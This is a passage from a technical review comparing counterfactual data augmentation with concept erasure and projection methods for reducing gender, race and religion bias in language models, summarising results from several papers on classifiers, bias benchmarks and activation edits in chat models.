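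A second task, detecting toxic comments, shows more clearly why the two kinds of method complement each other. The untreated BERT recognised toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than toxic comments about men. But changing the gender words in the same comments from male to female raised its recognition rate by 2.3 points, so which gender the model favoured depended on the measure.

CDA reduced the swap gap from 2.3 to 0.4 points but left the group gap almost unchanged, at 2.6. Reweighting alone more than doubled the swap gap, to 4.9 points, and reversed the group gap, so that the model recognised toxic comments about women 2.1 points more often. With both methods, the swap gap was 1.1 points and the group gap 0.6. The group gaps varied by one or two points between runs, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain, but the increase in the swap gap under reweighting is much larger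 than that variation.

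## Experiments that derive both methods from one transformation

Most comparisons of CDA with projection change several things at once. In Zhu and colleagues' test, CDA used a word list, INLP used gender labels, and the two may have started from different representations. A few recent experiments fit one transformation to the vectors and use it both to erase gender and to create counterfactuals. Because both methods then share vectors, gender labels and the fitted transformation, these experiments come much closer to isolating the difference between erasing an attribute and augmenting the data.

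### One map, two uses

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the representations of biographies, with a gender label for each.
2. Fit one map for women's vectors and another for men's, so that both groups end up with the same distribution. Each map is one-to-one, so two different women's vectors never land on the same point.
3. To erase gender, stop there and train the occupation classifier on the mapped vectors.
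4. To augment the data, take a woman's mapped vector and run the men's map backwards. This gives a counterfactual vector from the men's distribution. Add it to the training data with her occupation label, and do the reverse for men.

If f_w is the women's map and f_m the men's, a woman's vector x has the erased version f_w(x) and the counterfactual f_m⁻¹(f_w(x)).

Suppose the representation is a single, normally distributed number. Women's values average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and men's average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting 3 from the women's values and halving the men's gives both groups a standard normal distribution, which hides gender completely. A woman at 4 moves to 1, and reversing the men's halving then turns that 1 into 2. Her counterfactual is therefore one standard deviation above the average man, just as she was one standard deviation above the average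 woman.

According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), a perfectly erased vector can keep at most H(X | A) of information about the original vector X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute A is known. One-to-one maps reach this limit because anyone who knows the attribute, such as a person's gender, can reverse the right map and recover the original vector.

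Reaching the limit does not guarantee that the vectors are useful to a classifier. In the example, replacing the women's map with 3 − x also produces a standard normal distribution and loses nothing. But if the number measures surgical vocabulary, a high erased value now means a lot of it for men and little of it for women. The woman at 4 gets a counterfactual of −2, well below the average man. Infinitely many maps achieve perfect erasure, and the choice among them affects accuracy.

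### The linear version

*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) uses linear erasure to build counterfactual vectors. The method first projects out the direction that separates the average vector for men from the average vector for women. A linear regression fitted only on men then predicts, from the rest of a woman's vector, the value that a man's vector would have along that direction. Adding the predicted value along that direction gives her counterfactual.

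They trained a linear classifier in three ways to predict occupation from BERT's vectors of the biographies. The gap in the table is an average weighted by occupation size, so it is smaller than the root mean squares reported elsewhere. The last column is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

| Training vectors | Accuracy | Average TPR gap | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
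| Original | 79.32% | 0.070 | 0.81 |
| Erased | 79.13% | 0.059 | 0.66 |
| Original and counterfactual | 79.10% | 0.060 | 0.69 |

Erasure and augmentation give nearly the same results. The two-feature example from the mathematical analysis suggests why. In that example, women's vectors average (0.6, 1) and men's average (−0.6, −1), so augmentation creates a woman's counterfactual by subtracting (1.2, 2) from her vector. A least-squares classifier fitted to the original vectors and their counterfactuals gives a score proportional to x₁ − 0.6x₂. Projecting out the overall difference gives the same classifier, with the same 71.3% accuracy.

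Swapping the pronoun in that example gave 84.1%. The counterfactual vectors do worse because they change the job vocabulary as well as the pronoun. The average vector for female nurses, (1, 1), has a counterfactual copy at (−0.2, −1) that keeps the label "nurse". The average for male nurses is (1, −1) and the average for male surgeons is (−1, −1), so the copy is slightly closer to the surgeons.

Lemberger and Saillenfest got a similar result with artificial sentences about people's moods, for which they could produce exact counterfactuals, for example by changing Heidi to Hugh. They checked whether a mood classifier gave the same answer for the counterfactual vector as for the vector of the rewritten sentence. The answers agreed 83% of the time when the training data had no link between gender and mood, but only 72% of the time when most of the joyful people in the data were women.

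### MUtE

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, replaced the linear method with one that tries to match the groups' entire distributions. The name stands for Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure. Fitting it means repeating two operations:

1. Rotate all the vectors in the same way. The rotation follows the main directions of variation among women in one round and among men in the next.
2. Within each gender, reshape each coordinate separately into a standard normal distribution. A woman whose value is higher than 84% of women's, for instance, gets a value of about 1.

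The biographies took 70 rounds and the dialect tweets took 150. Both operations are reversible, so the same fitted map also produces counterfactuals. The first round moves the centre of each group to zero, so most counterfactuals are roughly a shift from one group's centre to the other's. This favours sensible pairings over flipped ones like the 3 − x map.

Applying the map requires knowing which group a text belongs to, which a classifier has to predict for new texts. If the prediction is wrong, the vector is transformed with the wrong map. In a test on artificial data, the counterfactuals of misclassified points moved in roughly the opposite direction from the intended one. Even so, a small neural network correctly predicted gender from the erased biographies only 53.2% of the time and dialect from the erased tweets only 50.2% of the time, both about chance.

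The table shows how occupation and sentiment classifiers performed. The demographic parity score is the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of predictions for each class, summed over all classes. Zero is ideal for both fairness measures.

| Data and treatment | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Demographic parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, untreated | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
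| Biographies, erasure | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |
| Biographies, untreated (augmentation test) | 78.3% | 0.171 | 0.568 |
| Biographies, augmentation | 76.1% | 0.105 | 0.470 |
| Tweets, untreated | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.269 |
| Tweets, erasure | 71.0% | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Tweets, untreated (augmentation test) | 75.8% | 0.155 | 0.268 |
| Tweets, augmentation | 75.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 |

On the biographies, erasure lowered accuracy by 9.8 points and the TPR gap by 0.073, while augmentation lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and the gap by 0.066. On the tweets, augmentation barely lowered accuracy, but it cut the gap by only 30%, compared with 40% for erasure.

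Erasure improved demographic parity by 32% on the biographies and 68% on the tweets, compared with 17% and 43% for augmentation. This difference is expected because erasure gives women's and men's vectors the same distribution, which makes any classifier predict each occupation equally often for both. Augmentation leaves the vectors of real people unchanged, so a classifier can still predict "nurse" more often for women.

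The two treatments used training sets of different sizes. For augmentation, Saillenfest used 50,000 original vectors and 50,000 counterfactuals. The erasure classifiers probably had the full training set of about 256,000 biographies, which would explain why their untreated baseline is 1.7 points higher. Each treatment's change from its own baseline is therefore more informative than its final accuracy.

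Much of the accuracy loss from erasure seems to come from this particular map. The tweets contain equal numbers from each dialect and each sentiment. If the four combinations are also balanced, as the untreated accuracy suggests, dialect does not predict the label, and removing it should barely reduce accuracy. Yet MUtE lost 4.8 points, while FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser, lost 2.5 and left a smaller gap of 0.079. On the biographies, FaRM did far worse than MUtE, with 55.4% accuracy, but Simai and colleagues' network kept about 74% on the same kind of vectors.

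A bad map also does less harm in augmentation than in erasure. After erasure, the classifier receives only mapped vectors, so every distortion affects its predictions about real people. An augmented classifier receives the original vectors when in use, and distorted copies make up only half of its training data.

For the augmentation rows in the table, Saillenfest fitted the map on one set of biographies with gender labels. He then applied it to a separate set with occupation labels, guessing each person's gender. A version that used the true gender labels did no better overall, with 75.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.099 on the biographies. A team could therefore augment its data without knowing the gender of the people in it. But the vectors still reveal gender, so augmentation doesn't help a team that wants to share the vectors without disclosing gender.

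These results come from a single author, and the method handles only one attribute at a time, with a fixed set of values. Saillenfest used counterfactual vectors and did not test classifiers trained on texts with swapped words, so the small loss of accuracy from augmentation may not carry over to ordinary CDA.

### Converting every vector to one gender

A counterfactual map can also replace vectors instead of adding more. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) used a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy to identify men's vectors, then moved those vectors into the women's distribution for both training and testing. Their map, MiMiC, uses a linear transformation and a shift to give the men's vectors the same mean and covariance as the women's while changing them as little as possible.

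This amounts to a form of erasure, because it makes the two groups harder to tell apart. It reduced accuracy far less than MUtE's erasure did. With BERT's vectors, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.5% and the RMS TPR gap from 0.155 to 0.093, while LEACE left a gap of 0.137. With vectors from Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.3% and the gap from 0.143 to 0.085. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) describes a method that searches for a good target distribution instead of using the women's, and in many cases this method left even smaller gaps.

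Saillenfest used the same linear map for augmentation on the biographies. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.3%, and the gap fell from 0.171 to 0.099. With MUtE's map, augmentation lowered accuracy much less than erasure did, whereas with the linear map it lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 1.4 for converting everything. This reversal is not firm, because the linear results come from two papers with different final classifiers and training sets. But it is a good reason not to conclude from MUtE alone that augmentation inherently lowers accuracy less than erasure.

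The reductions in the TPR gap are more consistent. For each of the three maps, erasing or converting the biographies reduced the gap by about as much as augmenting them did. Word swapping, which misses proxies, often left the gap on this dataset almost unchanged.

A correlation between attribute and label still limits what conversion can achieve. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with tweets, conversion lowered accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1% when dialect and sentiment were unrelated. When 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive, accuracy after conversion was 63.5%.

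### Turning altered vectors back into text

A change to a vector of 768 numbers is hard to interpret. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, made such changes readable by converting the altered vectors back into sentences. One language model generates a first draft of the text from the altered vector. A second model compares the draft's vector with the target vector and corrects the text, repeating this step up to 20 times.

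They altered vectors of biographies with LEACE, MiMiC and MiMiC+, which pushes the vector further toward the other gender. Human annotators then judged the gender of the person in the decoded text. After MiMiC, they read 86% of the originally male biographies as female and 82% of the originally female ones as male.

LEACE did not produce gender-neutral text. After LEACE, annotators read 66% of the originally female biographies as male and only 8% as unclear. A vector without linear gender information still has to be turned into text, and an English biography nearly always contains "he" or "she".

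The decoded texts changed in many ways besides pronouns. When Avitan and colleagues changed the gender from male to female, "maternal" and "domestic" became more common and "hardware" and "enterprise" less common. In the other direction, "developer" and "managers" became more common. The title "Dr." often became "Ms". In one biography, a paediatrician certified by a medical board became a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners. In another, the credentials changed from MD to RN (registered nurse).

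Decoding introduces its own errors, such as changed place names and numbers, so a single example proves little. For the word counts, however, the team compared the texts with decoded versions of unaltered vectors, which controls for most of these errors. The two-feature example also predicts the change from doctor to nurse, since its copy of the average female nurse moved towards the surgeons.

In Saillenfest's decoding test on 628 short biographies, 65% of the gender words in the decoded text matched the intended gender with the linear map, and 85% did with MUtE. But MUtE also changed more of the other content. The decoded text's overlap with a version in which only the gender words had been swapped, measured by the BLEU score from 0 to 100, was 60 with the linear map and 33 with MUtE. Saillenfest says the linear map scored higher largely because it left too much of the text unchanged.

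Avitan and colleagues then trained occupation classifiers based on RoBERTa on the original biographies together with the decoded ones.

| Training texts | Accuracy | F1 | RMS TPR gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86.4% | 79.6 | 14.3 |
| Decoded without any alteration | 81.5% | 72.1 | 13.7 |
| Gender words removed | 85.3% | 77.8 | 11.2 |
| Original and LEACE texts | 86.6% | 81.8 | 13.0 |
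| Original and MiMiC texts | 86.1% | 80.9 | 12.1 |
| Original and MiMiC+ texts | 85.8% | 80.3 | 10.6 |

Stronger alterations narrowed the gap more but also lowered accuracy more, though even MiMiC+ lowered it by only 0.7 points. MiMiC+ was the only one of the three to narrow the gap more than removing the gender words did, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Both effects could come from copies that, for example, read like a nurse's biography but keep the label "physician". Training on such copies teaches the classifier to rely less on stereotypical content, some of which is real evidence about the job.

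The loss in accuracy is small only when the originals stay in the training data. Training on decoded texts alone lowered accuracy by almost five points. The study has no classifier trained on the originals plus copies decoded without the gender change, so some of the improvement, especially in F1, may come from having a second wording of each biography and not from the change of gender.

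## Bias benchmarks for pre-trained language models

Bias benchmarks for pre-trained language models measure bias before the model is fine-tuned for a task. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) uses three of them to compare CDA, INLP and SentenceDebias on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and several later comparisons reuse its set-up. INLP reduced measured gender bias more than CDA did, but it made the models worse at predicting text. For race and religion, CDA usually had the better bias scores.

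### How the benchmarks score a model

SEAT, the sentence version of the word association test WEAT, uses a model's vectors for very simple sentences, such as "this is a" followed by a single word. In the test on careers and family, each career or family sentence w gets the score

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over the male sentences and b over the female ones. Cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The effect size is

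d = (average s for career − average s for family) / standard deviation of s

If the career sentences average 0.10, the family sentences average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.16, then the effect size d is 1. The ideal value is 0. Meade and colleagues ran six such tests for gender and averaged the absolute effect sizes.

StereoSet tests a model's predictions instead of its vectors. One example is "our housekeeper is ___", with "Mexican" as the stereotyped word, "American" as the anti-stereotyped word and "computer" as an unrelated word. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped word to the anti-stereotyped one (ideally 50). The language score is the percentage in which it prefers either of those words to the unrelated one (ideally 100).

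CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions". Its stereotype score works the same way. Meade and colleagues compare the probabilities of just the words that differ, which may favor whichever word is more common.

Perplexity depends on the probability p that a model gives to each token of a text:

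perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

Here n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. BERT predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, so researchers hide one token at a time and compute a pseudo-perplexity, which is not comparable with GPT-2's perplexity.

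The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a collection of tasks such as natural language inference and paraphrase detection. Researchers fine-tune a model on each task and average its scores.

### Gender bias in BERT and GPT-2

For CDA, Meade and colleagues continued pre-training each model on Wikipedia text with swapped words. For INLP, they trained classifiers to distinguish Wikipedia sentences containing male words, female words or neither.

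| Model and treatment | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | Language score | GLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.47 | 84.17 | 77.74 |
| BERT, CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.10 | 83.08 | 77.52 |
| BERT, INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 6.15 | 80.63 | 76.76 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.48 | 84.20 | 77.81 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.2 | 91.01 | 73.01 |
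| GPT-2, CDA | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.3 | 90.36 | 74.21 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.5 | 91.62 | 73.06 |
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.5 | 87.43 | 72.63 |

INLP scored better than CDA on every bias test for both models. In BERT, four of the six SEAT tests still showed statistically significant bias after CDA, and none did after INLP. But SEAT favours projection, because it measures the same kind of vectors that projection edits.

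INLP also worsened text prediction more than CDA did, raising perplexity by 38% in BERT and 41% in GPT-2. CDA raised it by 17% in GPT-2 and lowered it in BERT. SentenceDebias left BERT's perplexity almost unchanged but more than doubled GPT-2's, so a projection's effect on perplexity in one model does not reliably predict its effect in another.

GPT-2's language score rose slightly after INLP even though its perplexity got much worse. Preferring "American" to "computer" is far easier than predicting the next word of an article, so the language score can stay high even when the model is substantially damaged.

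The SEAT results for GPT-2 are of little use for judging INLP, because the untreated model showed no significant bias on any of the six tests. Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt SEAT, since StereoSet did detect bias in the same model.

Meade et al. (2022) rated Self-Debias as the strongest method overall, ahead of counterfactual data augmentation and null-space projection. Self-Debias prompts a model to write discriminatory text, then lowers the probabilities of the words that the prompt made more likely. It improved the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores of BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion. But it works only while a model generates text and does not change the model's representations, so it cannot debias an encoder for use in a classifier.

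### Race and religion

For race and religion, CDA swaps words such as "church" and "mosque", and INLP trains its classifiers on sentences that contain such words.

| Attribute, model and treatment | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, BERT | 0.620 | 57.03 | 62.33 |
| Race, BERT, CDA | 0.569 | 56.73 | 56.70 |
| Race, BERT, INLP | 0.639 | 57.29 | 67.96 |
| Race, GPT-2 | 0.448 | 58.90 | 59.69 |
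| Race, GPT-2, CDA | 0.139 | 57.31 | 60.66 |
| Race, GPT-2, INLP | 0.447 | 58.96 | 59.69 |
| Religion, BERT | 0.492 | 59.70 | 62.86 |
| Religion, BERT, CDA | 0.339 | 58.37 | 60.00 |
| Religion, BERT, INLP | 0.460 | 60.31 | 60.95 |
| Religion, GPT-2 | 0.376 | 63.26 | 62.86 |
| Religion, GPT-2, CDA | 0.138 | 63.55 | 51.43 |
| Religion, GPT-2, INLP | 0.375 | 63.95 | 61.90 |

CDA scores better than INLP in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except GPT-2's race score on CrowS-Pairs. INLP barely changed GPT-2. INLP's classifiers may have found directions that identify the listed words but have little to do with the stereotypes in the tests.

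Some of the differences are too small to mean much. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so GPT-2's drop from 62.86 to 51.43 comes from 12 pairs. On the same pairs, SentenceDebias took GPT-2 to 35.24, which is further from 50 than its original score. Scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs can change when someone repeats a model's pre-training from scratch.

### Better scores without less bias

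A model that chooses at random gets the ideal stereotype score of 50 on StereoSet, so a method can improve this score just by damaging the model. To estimate this effect roughly, suppose INLP makes BERT choose at random on a fraction q of the examples and changes nothing else. Random choice also gives a language score of 50, so the fall from 84.17 to 80.63 implies that q = 3.54 / 34.17, or about 10%. That much random choice would lower the stereotype score from 60.28 to 59.2, about a third of the drop that INLP produced. For CDA, random choice would account for about half of a much smaller drop.

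The calculation is approximate, because the language score covers all of StereoSet and the stereotype score covers only its gender examples, but it is a useful check on large losses. In Parihar and colleagues' experiment, ordinary CDA lowered BERT's language score by 11 points, and that much guessing would account for more than the whole improvement in its stereotype score.

Extra training may also explain CDA's results, since the CDA models were trained further on Wikipedia and the INLP models were not. Meade and colleagues suggest that this is why BERT's pseudo-perplexity improved. The test text also comes from Wikipedia, so the extra training prepared the model well for it.

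The extra training may also explain some of the bias scores. One method in the survey uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For this method, Meade and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia with more dropout than usual and no swapped words. The table shows GPT-2's SEAT scores.

| Attribute | Untreated | CDA | Dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
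| Race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| Religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

CDA and dropout changed the scores by nearly the same amount, whether the scores improved or worsened. The simplest explanation is that the changes come from the Wikipedia training both methods share, not from the swapped words. Dropout also achieved most of the apparent improvement that CDA did on religion in CrowS-Pairs, lowering GPT-2's score to 52.38. CDA's lead over INLP on race and religion is therefore weak evidence that swapping words reduces bias. A fair test would give a third group of models the same extra training on unswapped text with ordinary dropout.

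GLUE has a different weakness. Meade and colleagues point out that fine-tuning lets a model relearn information that debiasing removed. For example, the encoder can learn to store that information in directions that the projection doesn't remove. INLP's one-point loss on GLUE is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information the projection deleted. When Ravfogel and colleagues kept BERT's encoder fixed in their experiment with biographies, INLP lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

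Fine-tuning could restore the bias in the same way, and GLUE would not detect it. Good GLUE scores show only that a debiased model is still a useful starting point for other tasks.

### Combining the methods

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) extended the comparison to seven models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and to SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Its method, also called GRADIEND, learns how training shifts a model's weights when the right word is "he" and when it is "she", then edits the weights to balance the two.

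They ranked every treatment on StereoSet and SEAT within each model and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The table shows selected results for gender. The last three columns give the change in points from the untreated models.

| Treatment | Bias rank | Language score | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.17 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| CDA | 0.44 | +0.23 | +0.45 | +1.37 |
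| INLP | 0.67 | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.82 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.60 | −0.52 | −0.44 | −0.08 |
| LEACE | 0.36 | −0.49 | +0.01 | −1.71 |
| CDA and INLP | 0.75 | +0.97 | +0.36 | +1.86 |
| CDA and SentenceDebias | 0.57 | +0.01 | +0.50 | +1.25 |
| GRADIEND and INLP | 0.88 | −0.39 | −0.47 | −1.72 |

INLP again reduced gender bias more than CDA did, and combining the two reduced it more than either alone, with no loss on any of the three ability measures. In Zhu and colleagues' occupation experiment, where there was little for CDA to swap, adding CDA to INLP made almost no difference.

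The CDA results exclude both Llama models, so they cover only models that are easier to retrain. CDA raised SuperGLUE scores by 1.37 points when it targeted gender, 1.47 when it targeted race and 1.98 when it targeted religion. Because these gains are similar, they probably come from further training rather than from reduced bias.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. For race, the untreated models and those treated with CDA both had an average rank of 0.44, compared with 0.46 for INLP and 0.55 for SentenceDebias. For religion, the untreated models had an average rank of 0.33, compared with 0.54 for INLP, 0.58 for CDA and 0.64 for SentenceDebias. None of the methods significantly improved SEAT for either attribute.

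The word lists may be part of the difficulty. Drechsel and Herbold note that their training data for race and religion did not separate the different meanings of colour words or of words such as "Christian", which can also be a name. CDA and INLP, as Meade and colleagues applied them, have much the same problem.

### Projection in larger models

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied INLP and SentenceDebias to models with up to 8 billion parameters in *BIASEDIT*. They ran CDA only on GPT2-medium (about 350 million parameters) and describe retraining large models on swapped text as costly. The table gives StereoSet's stereotype score for gender, with the change in language score in brackets.

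| Model | Untreated | CDA | INLP | SentenceDebias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-medium | 65.58 | 63.29 (−0.21) | 63.17 (−5.15) | 67.99 (+0.29) |
| Gemma 2B | 69.25 | not tested | 52.17 (−12.50) | 68.86 (−2.65) |
| Mistral 7B | 70.19 | not tested | 69.22 (+0.35) | 68.36 (−0.61) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.25 | not tested | 68.17 (−1.43) | 68.55 (−0.22) |

On GPT2-medium, CDA and INLP reduced the stereotype score by the same amount, but INLP lowered the language score by five points more than CDA did. By the same rough calculation as before, guessing would explain almost a third of the large drop in Gemma 2B's stereotype score under INLP. In the two largest models, neither projection lowered the stereotype score by more than about four points.

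INLP made Mistral's and Llama 3's race scores slightly worse. On GPT2-medium, both projections did better than CDA for race and religion, unlike on the smaller GPT-2. The race scores were 61.36 with CDA, 60.00 with INLP and 58.97 with SentenceDebias, and the religion scores were 61.79, 58.57 and 56.64.

Xu and colleagues' own method, BiasEdit, trains small networks to rewrite some of the model's weights. It brought Llama 3's gender score to 49.18 but lowered the language score by 13.4 points. BiasEdit was also trained on other StereoSet examples, an advantage that CDA and the projections did not have.

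### Effects on truthfulness, knowledge and summaries

A language score does not measure whether a model still gives true answers. In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested debiased models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with good answers written by people, and with a language model trained to judge truthfulness. They also had the models summarise Reddit posts and measured how toxic each summary was and how faithful it was to the post.

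| GPT-2 treatment | ROUGE | Truthfulness rating | Toxicity of summaries | Faithfulness of summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.42 | 35.4 | 0.048 | 0.118 |
| CDA, gender | 0.40 | 50.0 | 0.007 | 0.061 |
| INLP, gender | 0.35 | 43.0 | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| SentenceDebias, gender | 0.04 | 56.8 | 0.293 | 0.136 |
| CDA, race | 0.41 | 34.3 | 0.008 | 0.057 |
| INLP, race | 0.36 | 46.7 | 0.053 | 0.139 |

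INLP lowered GPT-2's overlap with good answers more than CDA did, while CDA halved the faithfulness of the model's summaries and made them much less toxic. These measures do not compare social groups, so they show each method's side effects but not how much bias it removed.

The truthfulness ratings are hard to trust. SentenceDebias got the highest rating, although its answers shared almost no words with the good answers. Text that makes no clear claim may count as truthful because it contains nothing false. Korkmaz and colleagues found that debiased models often produced vague or unintelligible text or avoided the question.

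Korkmaz and colleagues tested CDA on two larger models, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama 2 7B, but did not test INLP or SentenceDebias on them. After CDA for race, Llama 2's ROUGE score rose from 0.29 to 0.52, while its truthfulness rating fell by about half, from 80.4 to 39.5. The researchers describe the rise in ROUGE as an improvement in truthfulness, but it could equally mean that the model gave more false answers worded like the true ones.

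On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge, CDA for gender lowered Phi-2's psychology score from 44.0% to 38.9%. It moved Llama 2's scores in the humanities and professional subjects up or down by at most 1.4 points. GPT-2 scored between 8% and 13% on these subjects, close to guessing among ten options, so its scores cannot show a loss of knowledge.

### Debiasing across languages

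Applying CDA or projection in one language may also affect a model's bias in others. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) debiased multilingual BERT with English, French, German or Dutch text and tested each version in all four languages. They used translated CrowS-Pairs samples and measured bias as the distance from the ideal score of 50. The table shows the results of debiasing with English text.

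| Test language | Untreated | CDA | INLP | SentenceDebias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 6.11 | 13.43 | 8.70 | 7.78 |
| French | 11.11 | 12.60 | 11.20 | 10.00 |
| German | 9.33 | 10.75 | 7.52 | 6.57 |
| Dutch | 17.66 | 16.84 | 13.96 | 15.14 |

Projections learned from English text reduced measured bias in German and Dutch, so part of what they removed was common to all three languages. In English, the model already had little bias, and every method made its score worse. Reusens and colleagues attribute such results partly to overcorrection, in which the model starts to assign higher probability to sentences that reverse the stereotype.

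Across all combinations of languages, SentenceDebias reduced the distance by an average of 13%, INLP by 1% and CDA not at all. But each of the three samples had only 40 pairs, so one pair could move a sample's score by 2.5 points. The study did not measure how debiasing affected task accuracy.

### Removing race and gender directions from chat models

Since 2025, researchers have applied projection to chat models while the models make decisions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. They found that the part of Gemma's activations that made its decisions depend on the name lay in a 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional layer.

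They then either projected that subspace out or replaced each applicant's values in it with the average over all races. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, is the standard deviation of the decisions for equally qualified applicants of four races.

| Gemma 2B | Bias, admissions | Acceptance rate, admissions | Bias, hiring | Acceptance rate, hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 13.54 | 55% | 8.55 | 64% |
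| Race averaged | 5.75 | 60% | 5.31 | 67% |
| Race projected out | 2.60 | 63% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Random subspace projected out | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

Projection worked better than averaging for admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone, which gives a perfect bias score of zero. Removing 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject everyone, in both tasks. Unless the acceptance rate stays reasonable, a bias score of zero is therefore as uninformative as a stereotype score of 50 from a random model.

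The race subspace also depended on how the prompt was written. Nguyen and Tan had found the subspace using profiles written in prose. When they presented the profiles as bulleted lists instead, averaging race in that subspace cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. In Llama, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

Karvonen and Marks removed far less and got more reliable results. They first showed that instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between the interview rates of Black and White candidates with the same résumé rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates.

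Their method takes one direction for race and one for gender at each layer. Each is the difference between two groups' average activations, scaled by how much each coordinate varies. For a direction u of length 1, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Ordinary projection is the case b = 0. The midpoint matters because activations can lie far from zero. If one group averages 10 along u and the other 8, moving everyone to 9 changes a typical activation by 1, while moving everyone to 0 changes it by about 9. Setting the component to zero worked in early trials on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

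With the midpoint edit, the differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from short artificial scenarios but also worked on real résumés, including those in which only the college suggested the applicant's race. The table shows the loss of accuracy on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- |
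| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not reduce bias by making them reject everyone. Karvonen and Marks also found racial bias of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could test the edit only on open models because it requires access to a model's activations.

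Refusing to choose can also look like fairness. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) describes a situation and asks, for example, which of two people committed an offence. In half of the questions the text does not say, and the right answer is "unknown". In the other half it does. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the score for the ambiguous half is a product:

score = (share of questions the model answers) × (2p − 1)

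Here p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect score of zero, regardless of which answer it would give if "unknown" were not an option.

In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba, researchers removed a direction that separates stereotyped answers from other answers. The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, but the score on questions with a clear answer fell in only 8. For age, the score on ambiguous questions fell from 0.344 to 0.101, while the share of questions answered fell from 98% to 65%. Answering less often would by itself have lowered the score to 0.229, which accounts for nearly half of the drop. In six categories, the model switched to "unknown" on 21% of the questions that the text did answer.

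The edit also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score, on a small sample of questions, from 54.5% to 31.8% and raised its perplexity from 11.6 to 57.4. Mistral 7B did almost as well as before on both measures. However, Li and colleagues subtracted eight times the component along the direction, which reversed it and made it seven times as large. A projection subtracts the component only once, removing it, so it would damage Qwen less.

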